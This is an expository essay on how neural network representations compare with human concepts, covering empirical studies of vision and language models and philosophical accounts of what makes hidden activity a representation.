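Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 image networks to see whether dimensions that people can't describe in one network also appear in others. They reduced each network's similarities among 22,248 images to 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. People labelled a representative sample of 1,059 dimensions.

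People saw no clear semantic or visual pattern in 78% of the dimensions least shared among networks. This was true of only 4% of the most shared dimensions, and people judged 80% of those to be semantic or mixed. So the partitions that people wouldn't choose were mostly ones that other networks hadn't learned.

This fits the idea that both people and networks pick up strong regularities in the world. But the odd dimensions contributed about as much to a network's similarities as the shared ones did. The sample of networks may also exaggerate the agreement because, as Mahner and colleagues point out, it consists largely of systems suited to tasks that people find useful.

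### What language models make of robins and penguins

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people consider a robin a much better example of one. Psychologists call this difference typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both categories and typicality within them. They used classic experiments from the 1970s covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, including furniture, fruit and birds.

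They took the vectors for these words from the input and hidden layers of more than 40 models and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them into as many groups as people had. They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

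The test for typicality was whether the word for a typical bird, such as "robin", had a vector closer to that of "bird" than the words for less typical birds did. At the input, the correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated the categories generally did even worse on typicality.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people. Their score is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group plus the spread of the items within each group. With eight items in two groups of four, the first part is 1 bit. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, but the spread has to be calculated from the models' own vectors, and k-means is designed to find groups with little spread in those vectors. Human categories would probably score worse even if they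 were ideal for every purpose people have.

The typicality result is more informative, but it depends on reading a concept from the vector for a word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead takes vectors from models as they infer concepts from context, and finds that these vectors predict human judgements well. Results are also more favourable when models do the task themselves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who obtained odd-one-out judgements from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. These judgements gave 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones. Models may therefore represent which birds are typical in some form other than the distance between two word vectors.

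### Texture and shape

Sometimes a network groups images by a property that people can see but give less weight. Texture is the best-known case. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested image networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reproduces two of them, a boat with the texture of a chair and an aeroplane with the texture of a clock.

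People overwhelmingly named the shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Texture works well for ordinary photographs, since a patch of fur is good evidence of an animal, so training does little to favor the outline.

The usual measure, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It excludes all other answers, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises neither. If a network names the shape for 150 images out of 1,000, the texture for 450 and something else for 400, its shape bias is 150 out of 600, or 25%.

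The images have problems too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture includes outlines from the object it came from. The texture also fills the background, which makes more of it visible. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on restyled images does. The original test may have encouraged people to match shapes, because they answered by choosing icons.

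Newer networks have moved towards shape on this test. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, compared with about 96% for people. Size may not be the only way to increase shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that change in the way a child's eyesight develops. A strong preference for texture was therefore typical of a generation of networks rather than of backpropagation in general. Even some older networks encoded more information about shape than their answers suggested. VGG-16, for example, had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped objects.

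### Patterns that people cannot see

Texture is at least visible. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of useful patterns that people can't see at all in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The experiment used adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that mislead a network, and had four steps:

1. They took small photographs from ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships.
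2. For each photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned the image to that class. To a person, the photograph looked the same as before.
3. They labelled the image with the new class. The result looked like a collection full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

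The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labeled "horse", for example, a network that learned what dogs look like would call every ordinary dog a horse. The network trained on these labels still classified about 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly.

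The invisible change was the main link between a photograph of a dog and the label "cat". The network could use it to recognise ordinary cats only if ordinary photographs of cats contain similar patterns. These patterns are therefore real regularities in the images, and a network that groups images by them is doing what its training rewards. The experiment doesn't show how far the patterns hold outside such collections, since some may come from how people took or processed the photographs.

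This is the strongest sense in which people "would not choose" a partition. Later work has blurred the boundary between patterns people can see and patterns they can't. Networks can learn to resist adversarial changes by training on them. *MAME* notes that changing the high-level activity of these robust networks can produce images that people also see as belonging to a different category. *MAME* uses people's responses to search for images that differ physically but look the same. Its results suggest that networks and people agree fairly well on high-level features but differ in early visual processing. The patterns that people miss may therefore lie mostly in fine detail, although the study doesn't show this directly.

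### Training on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a simple linear transformation of a network's activity made it agree much better with human judgements of image similarity. A transformation learned from one set of judgements also worked on two others. The hidden layer must already have contained much of the information needed to match these judgements, but weighted it differently from people.

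Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used this idea to retrain whole networks. They first fitted a linear transformation to one large image model, the teacher, using the THINGS judgements and how uncertain people were about them. The teacher then agreed with 61.7% of human choices, close to the estimated limit of 66.7% set by disagreement among people.

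Next, they grouped the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, into broad clusters based on the teacher's activity. They repeatedly drew two images from one cluster and a third from another, and used the teacher to compute the probability that each image was the odd one out. They then trained other networks, the students, to match these probabilities. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values so that the students would not lose what they had already learned.

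To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in sets of three. Some sets contained very different things, some contained things of the same kind, and others tested the boundary between two classes. The table shows how often the networks made the same choice as most people. Guessing would give 33%.

| Type of comparison | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
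|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between classes | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The student networks scored higher than people in two rows. A network that always gives the most popular answer will match the majority more often than a typical person does, so the higher scores don't mean the students are more humanlike than people.

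Before the extra training, some networks were nearly perfect at class boundaries but close to guessing on very different things. The labels they had learned from probably explain this. Unlike the shared properties in Saxe and colleagues' example, the label "salmon" doesn't train a network to place a photograph of a salmon nearer to a canary than to an oak, though visual similarity might. One of the original networks placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

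The students' groupings became more human, as expected, since they learned from human judgements. Their performance on other tasks often improved too. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Broad human categories therefore seem to contain information that is useful for more than imitating people.

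The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For very different things, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. But the student networks still ignored context, and Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that a perfect match may not be desirable, because people make mistakes and their judgments differ between individuals and cultures.

### A different code or a poor measure?

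A low score can mean that a network lacks a distinction, that it has the distinction but gives it little weight, or that the researchers looked for it in the wrong place. The success of linear transformations suggests that weighting explains much of the mismatch in image networks.

Differences in how much activity features produce may also explain some of the visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found. They added up products over all the units, so features that produce a lot of activity dominated the result. Lampinen and colleagues had shown that easy features can produce far more activity than hard ones that matter equally to the output. If colour is easier to compute than "is an animal", a network could look more visual than its use of the features justifies. We could check this by weighting the hidden activity by its effect on the network's answers and repeating the comparison.

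*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* finds that conventional image networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images and captions matched people best in their middle layers. A study that always uses the last layer could therefore underestimate how closely some networks match people.

The human judgements also complicate the comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier psychology showing that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and can even be asymmetrical. People comparing three pictures also have time to think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that human vision might also recognise objects in a largely visual way, even though people judge similarity by meaning. In that case, the comparison is between how a network recognises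 objects and what people think about them on reflection.

Asking a language model the question directly avoids the problem of choosing a layer, but a model that misunderstands the question will give erratic answers whatever its concepts are. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models for 35,000 judgments each, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches models to follow requests, was the best predictor of agreement with people. It may have improved the models' concepts, or only their understanding of the question. Models that scored higher on a separate test of following instructions also agreed more with people, which supports the second explanation.

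Still, part of the mismatch is real. Cages scored high on VGG-16's animal dimension, and lizards sat near fruit. Researchers can check both image by image. These differences in the hidden representations may affect a network's answers less than the similarity scores suggest.

### Do larger models sort more like people?

Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that an image network's size had essentially no effect on its agreement with human similarity judgements, while the training data and the task mattered much more. The 2026 comparison of 162 networks likewise found that neither size nor accuracy predicted how many widely shared dimensions a network had. Size may matter more in models that combine vision and language. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports that larger models' similarity ratings for pictures of rocks tended to correlate better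 with people's, with notable exceptions.

In Studdiford and colleagues' study, larger language models agreed more with people, but size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for instruction tuning, layer width and other differences. GPT-5.4 was much stronger than the open models on standard tests but agreed with people less than some of them did, so greater knowledge doesn't seem to require grouping things as people do. Even fastText, a simple method that gives each word one fixed vector, did notably well.

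The broadest evidence that newer models are moving closer to people comes from their answers rather than their hidden layers. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments that people had taken, covering subjects such as blame, physical reasoning and concept learning. Larger and more recent models matched people's average answers better, but this match improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. The best models explained 59% of the variation in people's answers to text experiments and 43% for video. Answers from one half of the human participants explained over 90% of the variation in the other half's answers.

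More capable models can be harder for people to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image models. They showed people examples of each feature and asked them to click where it would appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a model trained on ordinary class labels scored 86, while four more recent general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80.

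Agreement with people's broad categories and how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image both predicted these scores, though six models are too few to establish either relationship firmly. Performance on other tasks didn't predict the scores. People's own impressions were a poor guide, since they were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task.

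## Whether hidden activity counts as representation

Knowing what a hidden unit responds to doesn't settle whether the unit *represents* it. A puddle gets deeper when it rains, but it doesn't represent the rain and can't be wrong about it the way a map or a sentence can be wrong. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether hidden activity represents things in this sense or only varies with them, as the puddle's depth does with rain.

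### Features smaller than concepts

Smolensky (1988) argues in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that an everyday concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and that a single unit stands for something finer than a word's meaning. One of his examples is a network that forms the past tense of English verbs. People describe its task with words such as "go" and "went", but its units code sound features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

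He argues that a conventional program can use symbols with simple meanings because it can perform complicated operations on them. A unit can do little more than add up its weighted inputs, so its meaning has to be more complicated. If each unit stood for a word, activity would just spread from words to associated words, which might explain how quickly people name a word but not how they answer a question.

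If Smolensky is right, we should expect many hidden units to have no name, although a feature can be finer than the concepts in a task and still have a name. The family-tree network answers questions about people, and it represents Colin as a pattern over six units. His nationality is only part of that pattern, so it is a finer feature than Colin himself, yet "English" is an ordinary word. Smolensky's view explains why no hidden unit stands for Colin, but it doesn't predict how many units people will be able to label.

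Smolensky's view suggests that labels for hidden activity will usually be approximate. He compares descriptions in everyday concepts to classical mechanics, which works well in many cases although quantum mechanics is more accurate. He makes an exception for conscious rule-following, which he thinks everyday concepts describe quite precisely.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) reply in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* that psychologists have long analysed concepts into smaller features, so such features are not evidence for networks over conventional symbol systems. This seems right, since a conventional program could also store Colin as "English, youngest generation".

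### Meaning as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland looks at the whole layer instead of individual units. If each unit's activity is one coordinate, a layer of 80 units gives every input a position in an 80-dimensional space. Inputs with nearby positions have similar content, and the network's concepts are regions of the space.

Churchland's examples include a network that tells undersea mines from rocks, but he applies the idea to people too. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of his view of scientific theories, describes someone who sees what looks like a string sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a mouse's tail. For Churchland, this understanding is the activation of the brain's pattern for a typical mouse. On his account, a theory is a whole space shaped by learning, and the regions of that space need not have names.

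The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that "nearby" makes sense only within one space. Two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, or units that do different jobs. To say that they share a space, we would have to say that their dimensions mean the same thing, and Fodor and Lepore wrote that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". Laakso and Cottrell (1998) quote this passage in *How Can I Know What You Think?* and then answer it.

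This is also a practical problem, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match the units of one trained NETtalk with those of another. Fodor and Lepore saw a much more serious problem, because if nobody can compare contents across minds, we can't say that two people share a thought, and it becomes hard to see how communication is possible.

### Comparing distances between items

Laakso and Cottrell's answer is to compare the distances between items and ignore the units. Suppose one network has two hidden units and another has three, and both receive the same three colours:

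| Colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| Purple | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.7, 0.7) |
| Blue | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) |

In network A, purple is 0.5 from both red and blue, which are 1.0 apart. In network B the corresponding distances are 0.3 and 0.6. The two lists of distances have a correlation of 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units and the activities run in opposite directions. Rotating a layer's activity space also leaves the correlation unchanged.

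Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They likened the networks' different input codes to the sense organs of different species. Three of the four codes gave the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, one as plain numbers, one as binary digits and one as bumps of activity spread over five units. The fourth gave only the sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were in order of colour.

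In a second experiment they kept only the plain numbers, now for 61 wavelengths, and a version of the serial numbers, and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. These are the correlations for the others:

| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, three hidden units** | |
| Same input code, different random starts | Above 0.87 |
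| Different wavelength codes | Above 0.8 |
| **Second experiment, three to ten hidden units** | |
| Same input code, different numbers of hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Wavelengths against serial numbers | About 0.3 |
| Hidden layer against its own input, wavelengths | 0.23 |
| Hidden layer against its own input, serial numbers | 0.33 |

The last two rows show that the hidden layers did more than copy the distances in their inputs. Networks of different sizes arrived at similar arrangements when they had the same input code.

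The evidence is weaker for different "species", meaning networks with different input codes. The plain and bump codes were almost perfectly correlated before training, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. The networks with really different inputs agreed least, at about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low agreement to shorter training, which is plausible because agreement was higher in the first experiment.

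The shared labels must also account for some of the agreement. Training on five categories tends to cluster each category's members, as Harnad and colleagues found with lines. Two networks with five tight, evenly spaced clusters would have a high correlation even if they arranged the shades of red quite differently.

### What the objection still leaves standing

Churchland called this work a decisive answer. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that he had confused neural space, whose dimensions are units, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as the width of a nose. Laakso and Cottrell show how to compare the shapes of neural spaces, but two spaces can have the same shape and be about different things.

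Suppose someone trained the family-tree network on the same patterns of activity but said the 24 inputs stood for companies and the 12 relationships for kinds of contract. With the same starting weights, training would produce the same hidden layer, and the distances between hidden activity patterns would correlate perfectly across the two networks. Nothing inside the network would make it about families rather than companies.

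Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by comparing responses to the same inputs. But they take the connection between the network and the world for granted. Fodor and Lepore suspect that once we explain that connection, we won't need the space. If a dimension stands for redness because red things cause activity along it, they ask, why can't a state stand for dogs simply because dogs cause it?

Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments works less well against comparing distances. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also thinks that rocks are rather animate. Fodor and Lepore say that the two people's concepts of a rock may then differ, even though one person's space fits inside the other's. But the person who thinks rocks are animate should place them closer to turtles and further from bricks, so the correlation between the two sets of distances would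 fall. The measure can't determine how far it must fall before the concepts count as different.

They also point out that similarity is always similarity in some respect. A landscape with a tiger in it closely resembles the same landscape without one, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone there. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had to output an easy feature and a hard one, but the hard feature explained very little of the hidden activity. A network that lacked the hard feature could have almost the same distances between items and still often get one of its two outputs wrong.

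Another part of the original objection was that people know different things. All of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned the same samples with the same labels, so their agreement is little evidence about minds with different histories. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* likewise argues that Churchland's supporters can't use these simulations to answer that part of the objection.

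Researchers now routinely compare networks and brains by the distances between their activity patterns, a method called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that findings about networks and primate vision could contradict each other because researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanisms from these comparisons. There are also other ways to compare networks and brains, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and calls for agreement on basic principles.

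### Why responding is not enough

The philosopher William Ramsey raised a problem that arises even for a single network, and he developed it most fully in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. Suppose a hidden unit activates whenever the input is a vowel. Ramsey asks what we add by saying that the unit represents vowels, beyond saying that vowels activate it. A gun's firing pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and we can explain exactly how the gun works without saying that the pin represents the trigger.

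A common reply is that activity counts as representation only if later parts of the system use the information. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), writing about brains, require that other neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour, which experimenters can test by manipulating the activity. This requirement rules out a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, however neatly it responds, but not the firing pin, whose movement makes the gun go off. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen also acknowledge that researchers could describe the brain purely as a changing physical system, without mentioning representation.

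Ramsey does accept that the parts of an internal map or model can represent. A map is useful because the relations between its marks match the relations between places. Townsend (2023) extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to test accounts of networks based on this kind of structural match.

Some trained networks have a structure of this kind and seem to use it. In the networks that learned modular addition, the angles of two numbers determine the angle of their sum. In the language models that Baek and colleagues studied, the answers depended on where people lay in a cone of descendants. These examples answer Ramsey better than a unit that simply switches on, because the relations between positions help determine the output, and a firing pin has no comparable relations.

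### Success and error on new inputs

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, starts from the fact that many networks give correct answers for inputs they were not trained on. From a list of the weights, we could work out what a network does with each new input, but not why its answers are correct or what networks with quite different weights have in common.

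Shea thinks that looking for meaning in single units was a mistake. He looks for it in clusters of hidden activity, like the vowels and consonants in NETtalk, because inputs with nearby positions send similar signals to the next layer. In his view, we should describe a network's clusters as representations if four conditions hold:

1. The network correctly classifies some inputs that differ from those in training.
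2. The new inputs fall into the same clusters as the training inputs.
3. They do so because they share a property with the training inputs.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

A cluster then represents the relevant property that its training members share and that distinguishes them from other clusters. This offers a reply to Ramsey, because citing the property explains why a procedure fitted to old inputs works on new ones, whereas calling the firing pin a representation explains nothing further about the gun. Shea later published the argument in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

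His account also allows for error, because a new input can fall into a cluster without having the property the cluster represents. The network will then usually give the wrong answer.

One of Gao and colleagues' small language models gives a good example of such an error, though it involves a signal rather than a cluster. A long list diluted the model's signal for nesting depth, and the model output the wrong closing bracket. It is natural to say that the signal misrepresented the depth.

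The weakest part of Shea's account is its reliance on clusters. Nearby positions do lead to similar treatment in the next layer, as he says, but a trained network's weights can cancel large differences in activity and amplify small ones. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks might not form a cluster, even though it determined one of the outputs. In such cases, it would make more sense to apply the four conditions to the direction that the next layer uses. In Kurtz's DIVA network, only the output weights separated the categories, so the hidden layer may not have represented them.

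### What interventions can establish

Shea's conditions involve a network's success, but we also need to know which parts of the hidden layer contribute to it. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. They studied a network that answers 36 kinds of question about 350 animals, using a hidden layer that codes the kind of question it receives.

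They switched off different combinations of units in that layer and recorded how well the network still did. They then gave more weight to the more successful combinations and calculated *p*, the probability that a given unit was left on. A unit's importance is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, success doesn't depend on the unit, and its importance is 0. If *p* is 0.95, the network nearly always needs the unit, and its importance is 0.71. The importance is also 0.71 if *p* is 0.05, because the unit then hinders success.

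A unit's importance correlated with its activity at 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance, so judging by activity alone would have overestimated their role. Nam and colleagues also warn that removing one unit at a time can mislead, because removing a second unit sometimes repairs the damage. Their method accounts for such combinations, although interactions between units were small in this network.

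If a network fails when certain units are removed, that is good evidence that it uses them, but it doesn't show what they represent. To test that, an experimenter has to change the units' activity to a value that supposedly stands for something else and predict the new answer. For instance, switching the family-tree network's nationality unit to Italian should change the answer from James to Marco. If the network named nobody instead, the experiment would show only that the unit matters.

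Even the right answer would leave several interpretations open. The unit might represent being English, belonging to the first tree, or having relatives among the first 12 output units. These properties always occur together in training, so the interpretations all predict the same result. We would need new inputs that separate them, such as an Englishwoman who marries into the Italian family, though these might only narrow the choice.

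An intervention can also produce activity that never occurs naturally, for example by pushing a language model's activity off one of the curves that Bhalla and colleagues described. A strange answer may then reflect the disturbance more than the feature's meaning.

### The generation unit and the note classes

The family-tree network's generation unit has a familiar label. The hidden unit that sorts 12 musical notes into four classes, by treating notes four semitones apart as the same, does not. These are the results of applying each account to both:

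| Account | Generation unit | Four-class note code |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensky: a finer feature within a larger pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Churchland: position in the layer's space | Yes, as one coordinate | Yes, as one coordinate |
| Structural match | Yes, its levels follow the order of the generations | Partly, since rising semitones run through the classes in a cycle |
| Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen: use by later layers | Probably, but no direct test | Probably, but no direct test |
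| Shea: a property that explains success on new inputs | Some support | Not tested |

Smolensky's and Churchland's accounts include both very easily, but they would include almost any hidden activity, so they don't answer Ramsey.

The network answered held-out questions well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the generation unit counts as a representation under Shea's account. The people in those questions had already appeared in training, and Colin's input produces the same activity in the generation unit whichever relationship comes with it. Only the combinations of person and relationship were new, and the central layer processes those. The generation unit helps to explain the correct answers if the central layer uses generation as Hinton suggested, but he did not check whether it does.

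A new person would be a better test. Suppose the network learned only that Jane's husband is Andrew, who belongs to the oldest generation. In every other married couple, both people are from the same generation, so the unit would probably code Jane as belonging to the oldest generation too. If she were in fact Colin's age, this would be wrong, and the network would probably fail to find her father. The unit's activity would explain the mistake, just as it would explain a correct answer about someone who really was in the oldest generation.

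The note code has no test score on new inputs, but someone could leave a few keys out of training and see whether the network still recognised their chords. The code can also be used to predict where errors might occur. C, G and G♯ fall into the same classes as the C major chord, because G♯ is four semitones above E. A network that relied only on these classes would misclassify the three notes as a major chord. Dawson's network has other hidden units that could distinguish these notes from the chord, but nothing in its training required them to do so.

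So both cases need more experiments, and which ones they need doesn't depend on whether the property has a name. "Leaves the same remainder when divided by four" is as definite as "belongs to the oldest generation", and a network can misrepresent either. A familiar name mainly makes a property easier for researchers to notice.

A network also need not build its representations out of human concepts. Fodor argued that people acquire a concept by testing hypotheses, which they can state only in concepts they already have. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies that a connectionist network can develop a new representation in a way that cannot be explained by what its earlier states represented.

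It does matter whether the inputs share a relevant property. One hidden unit in Dawson's four-note network is useful only because the other two fail to distinguish certain chords, which is a fact about the network, not about music. Shea would probably not count this unit, taken alone, as a representation, although the network uses it and Dawson could describe what it does.

The patterns Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs are the opposite case. People can't see them, but they are real regularities that helped a network recognise new photographs. If a hidden layer groups photographs by such a pattern, the layer could meet all four of Shea's conditions and represent something people can't see.
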